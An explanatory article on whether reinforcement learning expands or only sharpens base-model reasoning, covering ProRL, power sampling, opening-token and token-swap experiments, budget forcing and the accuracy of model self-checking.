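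The base model's score has a similar problem. In Yue and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B solved 77% of AIME 2024 problems in 1,024 attempts, while the curriculum version reached 52.2% in 256. With more attempts and a different test setup, the base model could solve at least some of the problems that had looked out of reach.

Cai and colleagues also report that the trained models solved 226 of 538 problems that their starting models had failed in all 256 attempts, counting each model's problems separately. The 538 total is doubtful because it includes 86 unsolved problems for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, while that model's coverage figures imply only 53.

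### Training for much longer

Yue and colleagues left open whether more reinforcement learning could take a model beyond its base model's abilities. ProRL, a 2025 project led by NVIDIA researchers, attempted this by training for much longer than usual. Training started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, so the results concern a distilled reasoning model, not a base model.

Long runs of reinforcement learning tend to make a model's answers more alike, which leaves it little new to learn from. To counter this, ProRL's version of GRPO gave unlikely tokens more room to gain probability and concentrated on problems where the model's sampled answers included both correct and incorrect ones. It also penalised the model for moving away from a reference copy of itself, but periodically replaced that copy with a more recent version so that the model could keep changing.

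The ProRL paper reported that this training enabled the model to solve problems that its starting model had failed despite extensive sampling. Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on ProRL, tested this with up to 8,192 attempts per problem in mathematics and 16,384 on some logic puzzles. The second released version of the model solved 48 problems that the starting model did not, but failed 175 that the starting model solved. Only 9 of the 48 were in mathematics.

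Results varied widely between puzzles. On a hard version of graph colouring, where connected points must have different colours, the starting model was right in 12% of single attempts and the first version of ProRL in 96%. With 2,048 attempts, both solved every puzzle. Wu and colleagues show the starting model catching up completely on nine tasks in all. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the starting model 40%.

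ProRL stayed ahead at the largest budgets tried on three tasks: a pattern puzzle (arc_1d), a planning task (boxnet) and graph colouring with 20 points. These are the best candidates for a real extension of what the model can do. But Wu and colleagues used the same sampling settings for both models and varied only the number of attempts, so the starting model might still match ProRL with a different prompt.

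Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who were not involved in ProRL, built a test from problems that models had failed in all 1,024 attempts. To avoid counting correct answers as failures, they used only problems with whole-number answers and kept those for which a stronger model had reproduced the published answer. ProRL's starting model had failed 115 of these problems. The first version of ProRL solved 9 of them with 1,024 attempts at each, and the second solved 11.

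The researchers count every such success as an expansion of the model's abilities, but some could be due to chance. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 36% chance of failing all 1,024 attempts. If it does, it still has a 64% chance of solving the problem in the next 1,024. Choosing problems because a model failed them favours problems on which it was unlucky. Running the starting model again on the same 115 problems would show how many of the 9 or 11 successes could have occurred without further training.

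## Power sampling: better answers from an unchanged base model

A base model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt is right. In *Reasoning with Sampling* (October 2025), Karan and Du proposed a way to use extra computation to produce one better answer, without training, an answer key or a second model. Their method relies only on the probabilities the base model assigns to its own answers.

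Power sampling aims to draw each whole answer x in proportion to p(x)^α, where p(x) is the answer's probability under the base model and α is greater than 1. If one answer is twice as likely as another under the base model, it becomes four times as likely with α = 2 and sixteen times as likely with α = 4, the value used in most of the experiments. This sharpens the distribution without any training, so if reinforcement learning does little more than sharpen, power sampling should come close to matching it.

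### Why this differs from a low temperature

Lowering the temperature also raises probabilities to a power (a temperature of 0.5 squares them), but it does so one token at a time. Suppose a model can begin with token A, which leads to a single answer with a probability of 0.4, or with token B, which leads to two answers with probabilities of 0.3 each:

| Answer | Original probability | Temperature 0.5 | Power sampling, α = 2 |
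|---|---|---|---|
| A, only ending | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| B, first ending | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| B, second ending | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.26 |

At the lower temperature, the weights are 0.4² = 0.16 for A and 0.6² = 0.36 for B, so the sampler picks B about 69% of the time, then picks either ending with equal probability. Power sampling squares the probabilities of the complete answers, giving 0.16, 0.09 and 0.09, then rescales them to add up to one. The most likely answer becomes more common under power sampling but less common at the lower temperature.

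Karan and Du argue that this matters for reasoning because a few early tokens can decide whether a solution succeeds. An opening with many mediocre continuations may be more probable than one that leads to a single good solution.

### Drafting, cutting and rewriting

Drawing directly from this distribution would require adding up p(x)^α over every possible answer, which is impossible in practice. Karan and Du therefore use the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard statistical method that needs only the ratio between two answers:

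1. The model drafts a block of 192 tokens at a temperature of 0.25.
2. A program picks a random position anywhere in the text so far.
3. The model regenerates everything from that position to the end of the block.
4. The program either accepts the new version or keeps the old one.
5. After ten rounds of steps 2 to 4, the model drafts the next block, up to a limit of 3,072 tokens.

The program accepts a new version x′ in place of the current version x with probability

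A = min{1, [p(x′)^α × q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α × q(x′ | x)]}

where q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ when the current version is x. The q terms correct for the fact that the model proposes some versions more often than others.

In the example above, suppose the model rewrites the whole answer each time at temperature 1. With α = 2, the program accepts a move from the 0.4 answer to one of the 0.3 answers with probability (0.3² × 0.4) / (0.4² × 0.3) = 0.75. It always accepts the reverse move. After many rounds, the probability that it holds the 0.4 answer approaches 47%, as intended. Accepting some less likely versions helps the program avoid getting stuck on an early draft.

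### Results against reinforcement learning

Karan and Du compared power sampling with GRPO training on problems from MATH. These are the results for their two base models, with one final answer per problem. HumanEval is the set of 164 programming problems that Chen and colleagues used to test Codex.

| Model and method | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
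| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary sampling | 49.8% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 62.8% | 52.4% | 30.3% |
| Power sampling | 70.6% | 62.2% | 31.8% |
| GRPO | 74.0% | 56.1% | 35.4% |

Power sampling came within four points of GRPO on MATH-500 and did better on HumanEval, which tests a skill the GRPO training did not target. However, low temperature alone accounts for most of the gain on MATH-500, 19.4 of the 25.2 points for the Math model and 13.0 of the 20.8 for the other model.

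The table gives the two models identical scores with ordinary sampling on both HumanEval and GPQA Diamond, which may be a copying error. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) later measured 64.0% for Qwen2.5-7B on HumanEval with ordinary sampling, almost twice the figure in the table.

The paper's largest reported lead over GRPO, 59.8 points on HumanEval, comes from Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, which had already been post-trained. Much of the lead reflects an unsuccessful training run, since GRPO lowered that model's score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

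Power sampling also kept more variety than GRPO. Karan and Du drew several answers per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer. Power sampling had higher coverage than GRPO whenever they drew more than one answer, and it matched the base model's coverage at the largest number of answers. It therefore found solutions in fewer attempts than the base model without losing the rarer ones, but on this benchmark it did not solve more problems than the base model could with more attempts.

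Power sampling's extra computation grows with the length of the answer. Karan and Du estimate that the method generates N × T / (4B) times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, where N is the number of rounds per block, T the answer's length and B the block size. That is 8.84 times as many for an average answer of 679 tokens, and would be 40 times as many for an answer of 3,072 tokens. The rounds must also run one after another. Azizi and colleagues measured a running time 28.3 times that of ordinary sampling for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500.

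### Smaller gains on newer models and harder problems

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested power sampling on newer models, with these results:

| Problems and model | Greedy decoding | Temperature 0.6 | Power sampling | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B-Base | 71.80% | 71.10% | 73.45% | 84.37% |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B-Base | 74.60% | 75.98% | 78.53% | 89.26% |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B | 46.80% | 46.15% | 49.65% | 59.27% |
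| AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B-Base | 16.67% | 10.00% | 9.58% | 23.13% |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B-Base | 20.00% | 20.00% | 16.67% | 26.67% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B-Base | 13.33% | 9.58% | 13.75% | 22.92% |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B-Base | 23.33% | 20.83% | 20.42% | 26.25% |

On MATH-500, power sampling scored 2.35 to 3.50 points higher than sampling at temperature 0.6, which is 18% to 27% of the gain from GRPO. The same researchers recovered much more of that gain by using a few of the trained model's tokens. With eight attempts per problem, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 400 of the 500 problems using power sampling and 408 without it. The method mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

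Power sampling gave no consistent gain on AIME. The share of answers that never reached a final result rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, possibly because repetitive text is very predictable. Until an answer is finished, the program compares drafts of the same length, so a draft that has started to repeat itself can easily have the highest probability.

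Several differences in set-up could explain why these results are weaker than Karan and Du's. Part of the gap comes from the baseline, because sampling at a temperature of 0.6 already sharpens the output. Karan and Du's own gains on MATH-500 were only 3.0 to 7.8 points over low-temperature sampling alone.

Zhang and colleagues also used 16 blocks for answers of up to 8,192 tokens, which implies blocks of 512 tokens instead of 192. They kept ten rounds per block, although Karan and Du warn that larger blocks need more. Qwen3-4B-Base's answers to AIME problems were more than five times as long as Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers on MATH-500, so ten rounds may leave most of a long solution almost unchanged.

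Memorisation could also have helped in the original experiments. The Qwen2.5 models could complete many MATH-500 problems word for word, and a memorised solution would probably have the high likelihood that power sampling favours. Neither paper varies these factors one at a time, so it is unclear which matter most.

### Faster versions

Three methods published in 2026 aim at the same distribution but search for likely answers differently. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) replaces the rounds of rewriting with a correction to each token's probability. Before choosing a token, the program samples continuations of each candidate to estimate how much probability the answers that follow it will have after sharpening.

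In the example with A and B, A has one certain ending, so its correction is 1² = 1, while the correction for B is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. The weights become 0.16 × 1 = 0.16 and 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.18, so A is chosen 47% of the time, as power sampling requires. Ji and colleagues report that their method takes 2.5 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary sampling.

Power-SMC, Azizi and colleagues' method, generates many candidate answers in parallel at a low temperature. It gives more weight to candidates for which the model's probability was concentrated on a few options for each next token. When a few candidates hold most of the weight, it copies them and drops those with little weight. For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, Power-SMC took 1.61 times as long as ordinary sampling and scored 71.5%, compared with 70.6% for Karan and Du's sampler.

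*Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu, 2026) keeps the rounds of rewriting and changes only where the program cuts. If a model chooses its proof strategy at token 20 of a 1,000-token answer, a random cut falls early enough to change that choice only 2% of the time. Their program cuts more often where the model's uncertainty about the next token has just jumped, since these positions are more likely to be real decisions.

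They report improvements on several benchmarks, including AIME 2026. Zhang and colleagues had less success with a related method, which rewrote only at positions where a classifier, using the base model's uncertainty, predicted that the trained model would differ most. On 120 AIME problems, the share solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 30.0% to 24.2%.

### Choosing the likeliest of several answers

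A simpler method is best-of-N, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest probability. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, compared it with Power-SMC on Qwen2.5-7B:

| Method | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 63.1% | 31.4% |
| Best-of-N, by total log-probability | 62.6% | 32.2% |
| Best-of-N, by average log-probability per token | 67.2% | 32.2% |
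| Best-of-N with regular selection | 70.0% | 29.7% |
| Power-SMC | 70.6% | 31.9% |

On MATH-500, plain best-of-N, choosing by average log-probability, recovered 4.1 of the 7.5 points that Power-SMC gained over low temperature. On GPQA Diamond, it did slightly better than Power-SMC. A version that also selects during generation recovered 6.9 points on MATH-500. It writes 16 answers in parallel and, after every 64 tokens, copies the four most probable and discards the rest. This is close to Power-SMC, so the result mainly suggests that Power-SMC's exact weights matter little.

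Talwar and colleagues also argue that the existing samplers never reach the distribution they aim for. With a high α, Karan and Du's sampler accepted almost only more probable versions, then stopped accepting new ones. In one Power-SMC run that started with 64 candidates, the final candidates had only six different beginnings.

To test the effect of matching the power distribution more closely, the researchers fine-tuned models towards it. Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into very short answers, so they report no score for it. Every extra token lowers the probability of the whole answer, which favours short answers. For example, a careless 20-token answer with a probability of 0.9 per token has a total probability of about 0.12, while a careful 500-token answer with 0.99 per token has only about 0.007. Under the power distribution with α = 4, the short answer becomes more than 100,000 times as likely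 as the long one.

The existing samplers may therefore work partly because they fall short of their target. The fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not collapse and scored higher than every other method on both benchmarks. Talwar and colleagues suggest that a model must already tend to produce responses of sensible length before strong sharpening can help it.

They did not run Karan and Du's sampler in the accuracy comparison. Zhou and colleagues found that their own version of the sampler beat best-of-N in most settings with a similar number of generated tokens. So the choice of sampler may still matter, even if much of the benefit comes from selecting probable text.

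### When sharpening changes the majority

Sharpening can also make a majority vote less accurate. Suppose the 0.4 answer in the earlier example is wrong, and the two 0.3 answers are different solutions with the same correct result. Without sharpening, the correct result has 60% of the probability. With α = 4, it has only 39%, because the most likely solution outweighs the other two together.

In *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) drew eight answers per problem from three models and compared an ordinary vote with one weighted to imitate power sampling at α = 4. The weighted vote was less accurate than the ordinary vote in all six mathematics and physics settings, by 1.8 to 18.5 points. In the worst case, it scored 15.7%, compared with 34.1% for the ordinary vote and 21.5% for taking the first answer. In the three programming settings, weighted selection helped twice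 and hurt once.

The title refers to how sharpening can increase the total weight on correct answers and still change which answer has the most weight. In one set of mathematics results, the typical weight on correct answers rose from 0.433 to 0.464, but their typical lead over the strongest wrong answer fell from 0.132 to −0.072.

These experiments reweighted existing answers instead of drawing new ones, so one very probable answer could easily dominate a vote among eight answers. The models also used chat templates, and at least one was a reasoning model, so the results are only indirect evidence about base models. Even so, a tester shouldn't assume a method that improves single answers will also improve a vote.

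### Likelier answers or more reflection

None of these studies measured whether power sampling makes a model reflect more often, and Karan and Du's paper gives little reason to expect it. On MATH-500, power-sampled answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 679 tokens, only slightly more than the 600 of ordinary answers. None of the four power-sampled answers printed in the paper goes back over earlier work. In one, the model finds the remainder when a large negative number is divided by 18. It divides, multiplies back and subtracts to get the correct answer, 13, without questioning any step.

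The procedure resembles reflection in that it returns to earlier text and rewrites it. But the program selects where to cut, and the model writes the replacement without the old version in its context. No part of the procedure checks whether a step is correct, so a wrong step can survive every round if the model assigns it a very high probability.

Power sampling may even make words of doubt rarer. Suppose a base model gives "So" a probability of 0.5 and "Wait" a probability of 0.01. With α = 4, the ratio between them grows from 50 to more than six million, unless the text after "Wait" is much more predictable than the text after "So". Researchers could test whether checking itself becomes rarer by labeling which answers contain it, or by planting errors and comparing how often the model corrects them under ordinary sampling and power sampling.

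## How much one opening word and a few later tokens change

In most of the settings Zhang and colleagues tried, power sampling recovered none of the gain from reinforcement learning on AIME problems. They therefore changed individual tokens in the answers of Qwen3-4B-Base to find out which ones mattered. They compared the base model with a version they had trained by zero-RL, drawing 16 answers to each of 120 problems from AIME 2022 to 2025. Training raised average accuracy from 10.00% to 19.32%.

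### Beginning with "Alright"

The trained model usually begins its responses with "Alright", whereas the base model's openings vary. Zhang and colleagues made the base model start with that word and write the rest itself. Accuracy rose to 13.23%, and this increase was 35% of the gain from training. The share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 30% to 35%.

The 35% is a rough estimate. With the slightly longer opening "Alright, I", accuracy was only 11.61%, and the base model's accuracy ranged from about 8.2% to 10.3% across repeated runs.

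### Openings learned from training data

Wang and colleagues found larger effects with openings they chose using only the base model. They listed the 20 most probable openings of one or two tokens and sampled 16 answers to each of 30 problems with each opening. They then kept the opening whose final answers agreed most often, which requires no answer key or trained model.

For the base model Qwen3-14B, this method selected "Alright,", which raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 10.1% to 30.0%. A version trained with GRPO reached 26.6%. For Qwen3-4B, the method selected "To determine", so the best opening differs even between models of the same family.

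In another test, Wang and colleagues had one version of Olmo-3-7B write the opening and the other continue. These are the results on MATH-500:

| Opening written by | Rest written by | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 41.7% |
| Base model | Trained model | 43.7% |
| Trained model | Trained model | 75.1% |
| Trained model | Base model | 77.7% |

On these problems, the opening accounted for nearly all of the gain. It accounted for much less in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because AIME problems are harder and require more good decisions after the opening. Olmo's training data may also have made its openings unusually effective. "Okay" begins 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in its mid-training data, so the word may lead the model to continue in their style.

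To test this explanation, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token sample of the mid-training data and repeated that stage of training. Afterward, 37.2% of answers that began with "Chicken" were correct, compared with 2.4% when the data had not been edited. The opening word helped because the model had learned to associate it with worked reasoning, not because of its meaning.

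The opening word also affected how often Olmo used phrases that suggest a check, which appeared in 97% of answers that began with "Okay" and 5% of those that began with "To". A single word can therefore greatly change how often a base model appears to reflect.

The "Okay" opening raised Olmo's coverage with 16 attempts on MATH-500 only from 94.0% to 95.4%, so it mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. Wang and colleagues distinguish what a model can do from what it is likely to do, and this result is mainly about what it is likely to do. None of the openings tested worked for Llama-3.1-8B, and the best one for Qwen2.5-Math-7B added less than three points.

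### Borrowing tokens from the trained model

To measure the effect of later choices, Zhang and colleagues ran the base model and the trained model side by side on the same text:

1. Both models calculate probabilities for the next token.
2. If their most probable tokens differ, the program writes the trained model's choice.
3. If they agree, the program samples a token from the base model at a temperature of 0.6.
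4. Both models receive the new token, and the process repeats.

Suppose an answer has just reached a total of 118. The base model's most likely next token starts a new section heading, while the trained model's is "Wait". The program writes "Wait". If a comma is then the most likely next token for both models, the program samples from the base model and usually gets the comma.

About 4% of the tokens came from the trained model, including "Alright" at the start of every answer. Accuracy reached 18.44%, recovering 90.5% of the gain (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%).

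Zhang and colleagues also ran a control to check whether the improvement came from the trained model's choices or from using the most likely token instead of sampling. They again began with "Alright", but where the two models disagreed, they inserted the base model's own most likely token.

| Method | Accuracy, one attempt | Solved at least once in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% | 30.00% |
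| "Alright", then base model alone | 13.23% | 35.00% |
| "Alright", then base model's first choice at disagreements | 14.74% | 36.67% |
| Trained model's first choice at disagreements | 18.44% | 43.33% |
| Trained model | 19.32% | 40.00% |

After the same opening, the trained model's choices added 5.2 points, while the base model's own first choices added only 1.5. Most of the benefit therefore came from the choice of token.

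The 4% figure understates the trained model's contribution. An answer contained about 250 tokens from the trained model, and each one affected everything the base model wrote afterwards. The answers averaged 6,217 tokens, almost as long as the trained model's own answers and nearly twice as long as those the base model wrote alone.

The procedure is also close to running the trained model itself. If the program took the shared first choice wherever the models agreed, instead of sampling, it would write exactly what the trained model writes under greedy decoding. It is therefore unsurprising that the two were close in accuracy. The low rate of disagreement between the models is more informative than the match in accuracy.

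This experiment shows where the gain lies, but not how to get the same performance from a base model alone. The trained model has to run on the text at every step to select where to intervene and supply the token. The base model's uncertainty is a good indicator of where training changed the probabilities most, but it doesn't identify the right token to use there.

### Swapping tokens in both directions

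Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, had already done a similar experiment with Qwen2.5-32B and two zero-RL versions of it, one trained by Zeng and colleagues and the other DAPO-32B. They swapped tokens where the two models' probabilities differed by more than a set amount. As well as adding the trained model's tokens to the base model's answers, they added the base model's tokens to the trained model's answers. These are the results on AIME 2024:

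| Trained version | Main writer | Tokens swapped per answer | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues' | Base model | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| Zeng and colleagues' | Trained model | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| DAPO-32B | Base model | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO-32B | Trained model | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Swapping in about 30 of the base model's tokens was enough to remove the gain from Zeng and colleagues' training, although most of those tokens looked reasonable. DAPO-32B gained more from training, and reproducing or removing its gain took more swaps.

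Most of the borrowed tokens were already likely under the base model. Where the models differed substantially, the trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three over 80% of the time for DAPO-32B and over 90% for the other version. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that training changed the preferred token at only 1.0% to 4.1% of positions, and that the new token was, on average, about the base model's second choice.

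This supports the view that reinforcement learning sharpens abilities the base model already has. But a sequence of tokens can be very unlikely even when each token is fairly likely. If an answer needed 38 particular tokens and the base model gave each a probability of 25%, it would choose all of them about once in 10²³ attempts. In practice many different tokens would work, so the true chance of a good answer is much higher, but it can still be low for the same reason.

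### Coverage with 256 attempts

Zhang and colleagues then drew hundreds of answers per problem to see whether borrowing tokens also reduced coverage, as reinforcement learning often does:

| Method, 120 AIME problems | One attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
| Borrowed tokens | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% |

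The base model caught up with the trained one at 256 attempts, but borrowing tokens gave coverage 6.1 points higher than the trained model's (95% interval from 0.8 to 11.0). Combining answers from both models did not have this effect. When Zhang and colleagues took 92% of the answers from the trained model and the rest from the base model, coverage was 61.45%. The trained model's choices can therefore help without all of the narrowing that usually comes with them.

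The 5.9-point lead over the base model is less certain, because its interval is −0.3 to 10.7. The comparison also gives each method the same number of attempts, although borrowing tokens requires running two models at every step and produces longer answers. Doubling the base model's attempts from 128 to 256 raised its coverage by about 9 points, so with equal computation it might have matched or overtaken the combination.

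### Inserting "Wait" by rule

Because the trained model writes "Wait" much more often than the base model, Zhang and colleagues tested whether adding such words alone could improve the base model. One rule inserted "Wait" whenever the base model began a new section straight after a formula. Another inserted "Re", the beginning of words such as "Re-examining", under a similar condition. They also tried making "Re" more probable without forcing it.

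| Rule | Accuracy, one attempt | Solved at least once in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.00% | 30.00% |
| Force "Wait" | 4.48% | 20.83% |
| Force "Re" | 4.32% | 10.83% |
| Force both | 2.29% | 8.33% |
| Make "Re" more probable (smaller increase) | 8.54% | 24.17% |
| Make "Re" more probable (larger increase) | 8.49% | 24.17% |

Forcing the words cut accuracy by more than half. The milder changes lowered it by about 1.5 points, which could be variation between runs.

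A more flexible rule inserted "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most probable tokens. Accuracy was 6.25%, and all 282 answers with six or more insertions were wrong. The rule inserted nothing in 1,472 of the 1,920 answers, and 117 of those were correct. Only three of the other 448 were correct, although we would expect roughly 40 to 80 given the base model's usual accuracy. The insertions themselves probably caused most of this shortfall, though the model may already have been struggling with some of those answers.

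Wang and colleagues found that the position of "Okay" mattered in a similar way. With no insertion, Olmo-3-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 was 38%. Inserting "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph of its answers raised accuracy to 69–71%, while inserting it at the start of the third to sixth paragraphs lowered accuracy to 23–30%.

These results are compatible with the experiments in which adding "Wait," helped half-trained base models recover from planted errors. All the supplied reasoning in those tests was wrong, so interrupting it was always justified, whereas a fixed rule also interrupts correct reasoning.

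### Adding "Wait" when a model tries to stop

Many researchers know "Wait" from budget forcing, a method that Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *s1*. When the model is about to end its reasoning, the program blocks the end token and adds "Wait", so the model continues. In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry". After "Wait", it reread the question, counted again and got three.

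Muennighoff and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a post-trained model rather than a base model, and fine-tuned it on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by a Google model. They suggest that the ability to reason came from pretraining and that the fine-tuning only activated it. Budget forcing doesn't test that, because the model had already been trained on long examples of how such reasoning continues.

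The gain was also small. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 50% to 57%, which is 15 problems out of 30 compared with 17. When the researchers made the model continue twice, the added text made this difference:

| Text added | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model stops normally | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Nothing (end blocked) | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
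| "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

"Wait" solved only one more AIME problem than "Hmm" and did no better on the other two benchmarks. The gains levelled off after about six continuations, and the model could repeat itself if its attempts to stop were blocked too often.

Later tests were less encouraging. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that adding "Wait" could raise accuracy, lower it or leave it unchanged. Most answers hardly changed, and on some problems the model switched back and forth between answers. In *Budget Internalization* (2026), a Qwen3.5-4B model trained by RLVR with a limit of about 4,000 tokens wrote more after "Wait", but the extra text did not restore the benefit of longer reasoning.

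### Being able to check and choosing when to

An AIME problem from Zhang and colleagues' experiment shows why the timing of a check can matter. The task is to count the pairs of integers (x, y) from −100 to 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The equation splits into two simpler ones, with 51 and 67 solutions. The pair (0, 0) satisfies both, so the correct total is 117, not 118.

The base model could split the equation but never checked for an overlap, and it failed all 16 attempts. With borrowed tokens, it succeeded in 10. In one of these answers, the program wrote "Wait" right after the total of 118. The text that followed checked for pairs in both groups, found (0, 0) and subtracted one. The base model wrote most of that check itself, so it could carry out the check once something had started it.

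This fits Venhoff and colleagues' view that training mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has. But the experiment, like their activation steering, relied on a trained model to decide when to use them. It also changed much more than the timing of checks. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 successful answers to problems that the base model had always failed. About three quarters of the 9,099 changes in them were ordinary rewording, and only 2.6% were opening words, words such as "Wait", or the prefix "Re". The researchers did not test the effect of those few words alone. They propose keeping only the reflective words where the trained model would write them, and comparing the result with a rule that inserts them equally often.

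A well-timed doubt does not always help, either. In a geometry problem, the base model placed the diagonals of a rhombus along the axes, an assumption the problem did not allow. The program wrote "Wait" at the right moment, and the next sentence was a question about whether the diagonals had to lie there. But the answer kept the assumption and ended with 959 instead of 480.

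## Whether models that check their answers check them correctly

In the rhombus problem, the model checked its work but reached the wrong verdict. Counting reflective words or steps shows how often a model checks its work, but not how often its verdicts are right.

### Prompted self-correction in 2023

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested whether chat models could improve their answers by reviewing them without outside help. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and then answered again using its review. They tried this on GSM8K and on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge:

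| Model | GSM8K, first answer | After one review | After two | CommonSenseQA, first answer | After one review | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% | 84.0% | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama-2-70B (chat) | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% |

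Every model finished with a lower score than it had before checking its answers. On 200 GSM8K questions, GPT-4's correct answers fell from 191 to 178. It had only nine wrong answers to fix, so even if it had fixed them all, changing one in twenty of its correct answers to a wrong one would have cancelled the gain.

Earlier studies had reported large improvements from self-correction, but Huang and colleagues found that some of them had used the answer key to stop the review as soon as the model's answer was correct. With that help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.8% to 89.7%, but a gain of this size requires little skill at checking. Each question has five options, so replacing every wrong answer with a random untried option would raise accuracy to about 88% after two rounds.

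In another case, review helped because the first prompt had not stated the task's full requirements. An earlier study had used review to raise the score on a constrained writing task from 44.0% to 67.0%. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% before any review and 75.1% after it.

Developers have since trained reasoning models that review their work without being asked. Prompting alone still does little for ordinary instruction-following models. In *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Han, Di and colleagues (2026) prompted three such models to criticise and revise their answers. Average accuracy over eight test sets fell from 43.6% to 38.4% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 24.7% to 8.6% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and barely changed for the 3B version of Qwen. Llama's score on ARC, a multiple-choice science test, dropped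 to 8.8%, far below chance, so the scorer probably could not read many of its revised answers.

### How many wrong answers pass

Han and colleagues also measured how accurately Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judged its own answers to mathematics problems. It accepted 93% of its correct answers, but only 41% of the answers it accepted were correct. Overall, 56% of its verdicts were right. The paper labels this model "Base" because the researchers' own training started from it, but it had already been post-trained.

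These three figures imply that about 31% of the model's answers were correct and that it accepted about 60% of the wrong ones. Both estimates are rough because each figure is an average over several sets of problems.

Suppose a model with these habits judges 100 answers, of which 30 are correct:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28 | 2 | 30 |
| Wrong answers | 42 | 28 | 70 |
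| All answers | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Of the 70 accepted answers, 28 are correct. Checking has raised the share of correct answers from 30% to 40%, but a user who trusts every accepted answer will still be wrong 60% of the time.

The model's verdict is right for 56 of the 100 answers, whereas a checker that rejected everything would be right for 70. Yet rejecting everything would be useless for finding a correct answer, so the percentage of correct verdicts is a poor guide to a checker's value. A more useful figure is the share of accepted answers that are correct:

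share correct = p × s / [p × s + (1 − p) × f]

Here p is the share of all answers that are correct, s is the chance that the checker accepts a correct answer, and f is the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The checker helps more the further s exceeds f. Checking twice and keeping only answers that pass both times would raise the share of kept answers that are correct to 51% if the two verdicts were independent. They probably aren't, because a model that misses an error once is likely to miss it again.

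*ReFlect* (Huang, 2026) reports that nine checking methods accepted between 76% and 98% of wrong answers on 300 problems in mathematics, logic, finance and other fields. The models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B.

The paper defines these rates loosely. They appear to be the share of wrong answers that were accepted, but they could instead be the share of accepted answers that were wrong. In that case, a checker that accepted everything would have a rate of about 80%, because the models scored only about 20% on these problems. One of the nine methods had access to the correct answers and still had a rate of 87%, which is hard to explain if the rate is the share of wrong answers that were accepted. Partly correct answers also counted as wrong.

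A smaller experiment in the same paper is easier to interpret. After every three steps, the models had to complete a five-point checklist about their own reasoning. In a sample of 100 checklists, the models reported no problems in 90. The checklist changed the answer in only one of 120 runs, although the models got most of the questions wrong.

### Training a model to judge answers

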